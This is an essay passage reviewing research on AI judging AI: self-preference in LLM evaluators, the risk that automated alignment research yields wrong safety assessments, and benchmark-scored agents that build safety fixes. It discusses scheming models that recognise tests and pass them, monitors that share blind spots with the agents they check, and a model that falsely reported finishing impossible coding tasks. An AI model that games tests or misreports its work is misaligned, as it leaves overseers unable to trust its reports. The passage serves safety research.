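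Researchers disagree about how much models favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The models also favoured answers from models in their own family, and hiding who wrote each answer barely reduced the bias. But a model that can't tell which of two answers is better may pick its own without being biased towards it. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this uncertainty, the apparent self-preference almost vanished on a set of mathematics problems but remained significant in 7 of 11 models on a multiple-choice test.

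### Safety assessments that convince and are wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if AI agents take over more and more of alignment research, and each generation helps to show that the next is safe, the result could be a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, are worried about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

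One such task is judging how far test results apply to the model researchers care about. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.

An assessment can also go wrong in how it combines the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, that a harmless model always passes a certain kind of test, and that a scheming one passes half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 9,000. But if a scheming model would pass either all ten or none, depending on whether it can recognise tests of this kind, ten passes are no more evidence than one, and the chance is about 1 in 19. Treating the tests as independent would then make the assessment wrong by a factor of nearly 500, even if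 every test result were accurate.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI system's mistakes would be harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so if an agent's early reports contain 100 errors and reviewers catch 80, training may remove errors like those 80 and leave errors like the 20 that reviewers missed. Agents also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Agents can produce so many studies that nobody can trace which ones depend on the same assumption. Some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

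This is a forecast, and most of the misbehaviour cited to support it is still easy to catch. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of trials. The strongest part of the argument is that a company that trusts a wrong safety assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error, whereas most sciences recover from errors of judgement because later experiments expose them.

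In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about some kinds of research than others. People can judge what he calls "number-go-up" research by whether a score improved. In "normal science", they can check whether an experiment supports a hypothesis or a proof is valid. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they mostly have to rely on thinking about the question, and people have a much poorer record of agreeing on the answers.

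By this division, testing whether the lie detector responds to instructions is normal science, and an AI system could do much of it. Whether a detector that works on today's models would work on far more capable ones is largely a conceptual question, as is much of builder/breaker. An AI breaker could produce many failure stories quickly, but somebody would have to decide which are plausible.

Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of judging the rest. Bowkis and colleagues see less of a boundary between experimental work and the rest. Even an agent that runs routine attacks on a model has to choose which behaviour to look for and how to interpret an odd response, and those choices affect what people conclude from the experiment.

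### Letting benchmarks judge

One way to avoid fallible human judgement is to judge results by benchmarks instead. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme that did this for ten known problems, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and tried them on small models. To score well, an agent had to improve three to five safety benchmarks at once, and a method failed if it made the model noticeably less capable.

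The project included several checks that human authors could copy. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or did not match their description. The researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents to test whether improvements were real.

The top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues had also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The researchers don't consider this comparison fair, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150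 attempts.

The study is good evidence that AI systems can do useful safety research when a benchmark can measure success. Chen and colleagues present it as a safer case than the one that worries Bowkis and colleagues, since no person has to judge whether a fix works. But people still had to choose the benchmarks, and the choice mattered, since the agents' improvements didn't generalise when they worked on only one. A high score on a deception benchmark also doesn't show whether a much more capable model would deceive people in a situation the benchmark doesn't cover. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

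### When objections are cheap

For now, an AI critic saves an author much of the work of finding possible mistakes but gives her more work checking which ones are real. That can be worth her time. If each of the 316 flags in the GPT-5 study took 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take 79 hours and turn up 86 serious mistakes, or about one an hour.

An AI critic becomes less useful as the draft improves. Suppose its first pass reports ten real mistakes and two false alarms. The author corrects the mistakes and runs the critic again. If it keeps producing about two each time, soon nearly everything it reports will be a false alarm, and she will never get a clean report. She needs to decide in advance when to stop, as Karnofsky advised for checking one's own work.

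None of these studies measured how AI criticism affects an author's motivation, so the effects described here are inferred. An author may find a private objection from a machine less painful than one from a colleague, and she can get it before she has spent months on the idea. But a newcomer who receives forty objections to her first draft may conclude that she doesn't belong in the field, even if thirty-five are trivial. A researcher who enjoys building may also end up spending her days answering objections. She might then start dismissing them by habit and overlook a flaw that should have stopped the project.

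The author also has to judge how serious each objection is, and people can misjudge objections to their own work, which is why outside critics were attractive in the first place. Koriat's volunteers, for example, paid little attention to the strength of the reasons they had written against their answers. The author could ask the critic to attach a quick test to each objection and to list first those that would change her conclusion. A colleague could then recheck ten randomly chosen objections from those she dismissed, and should go through the rest if two or three turn out to be serious.
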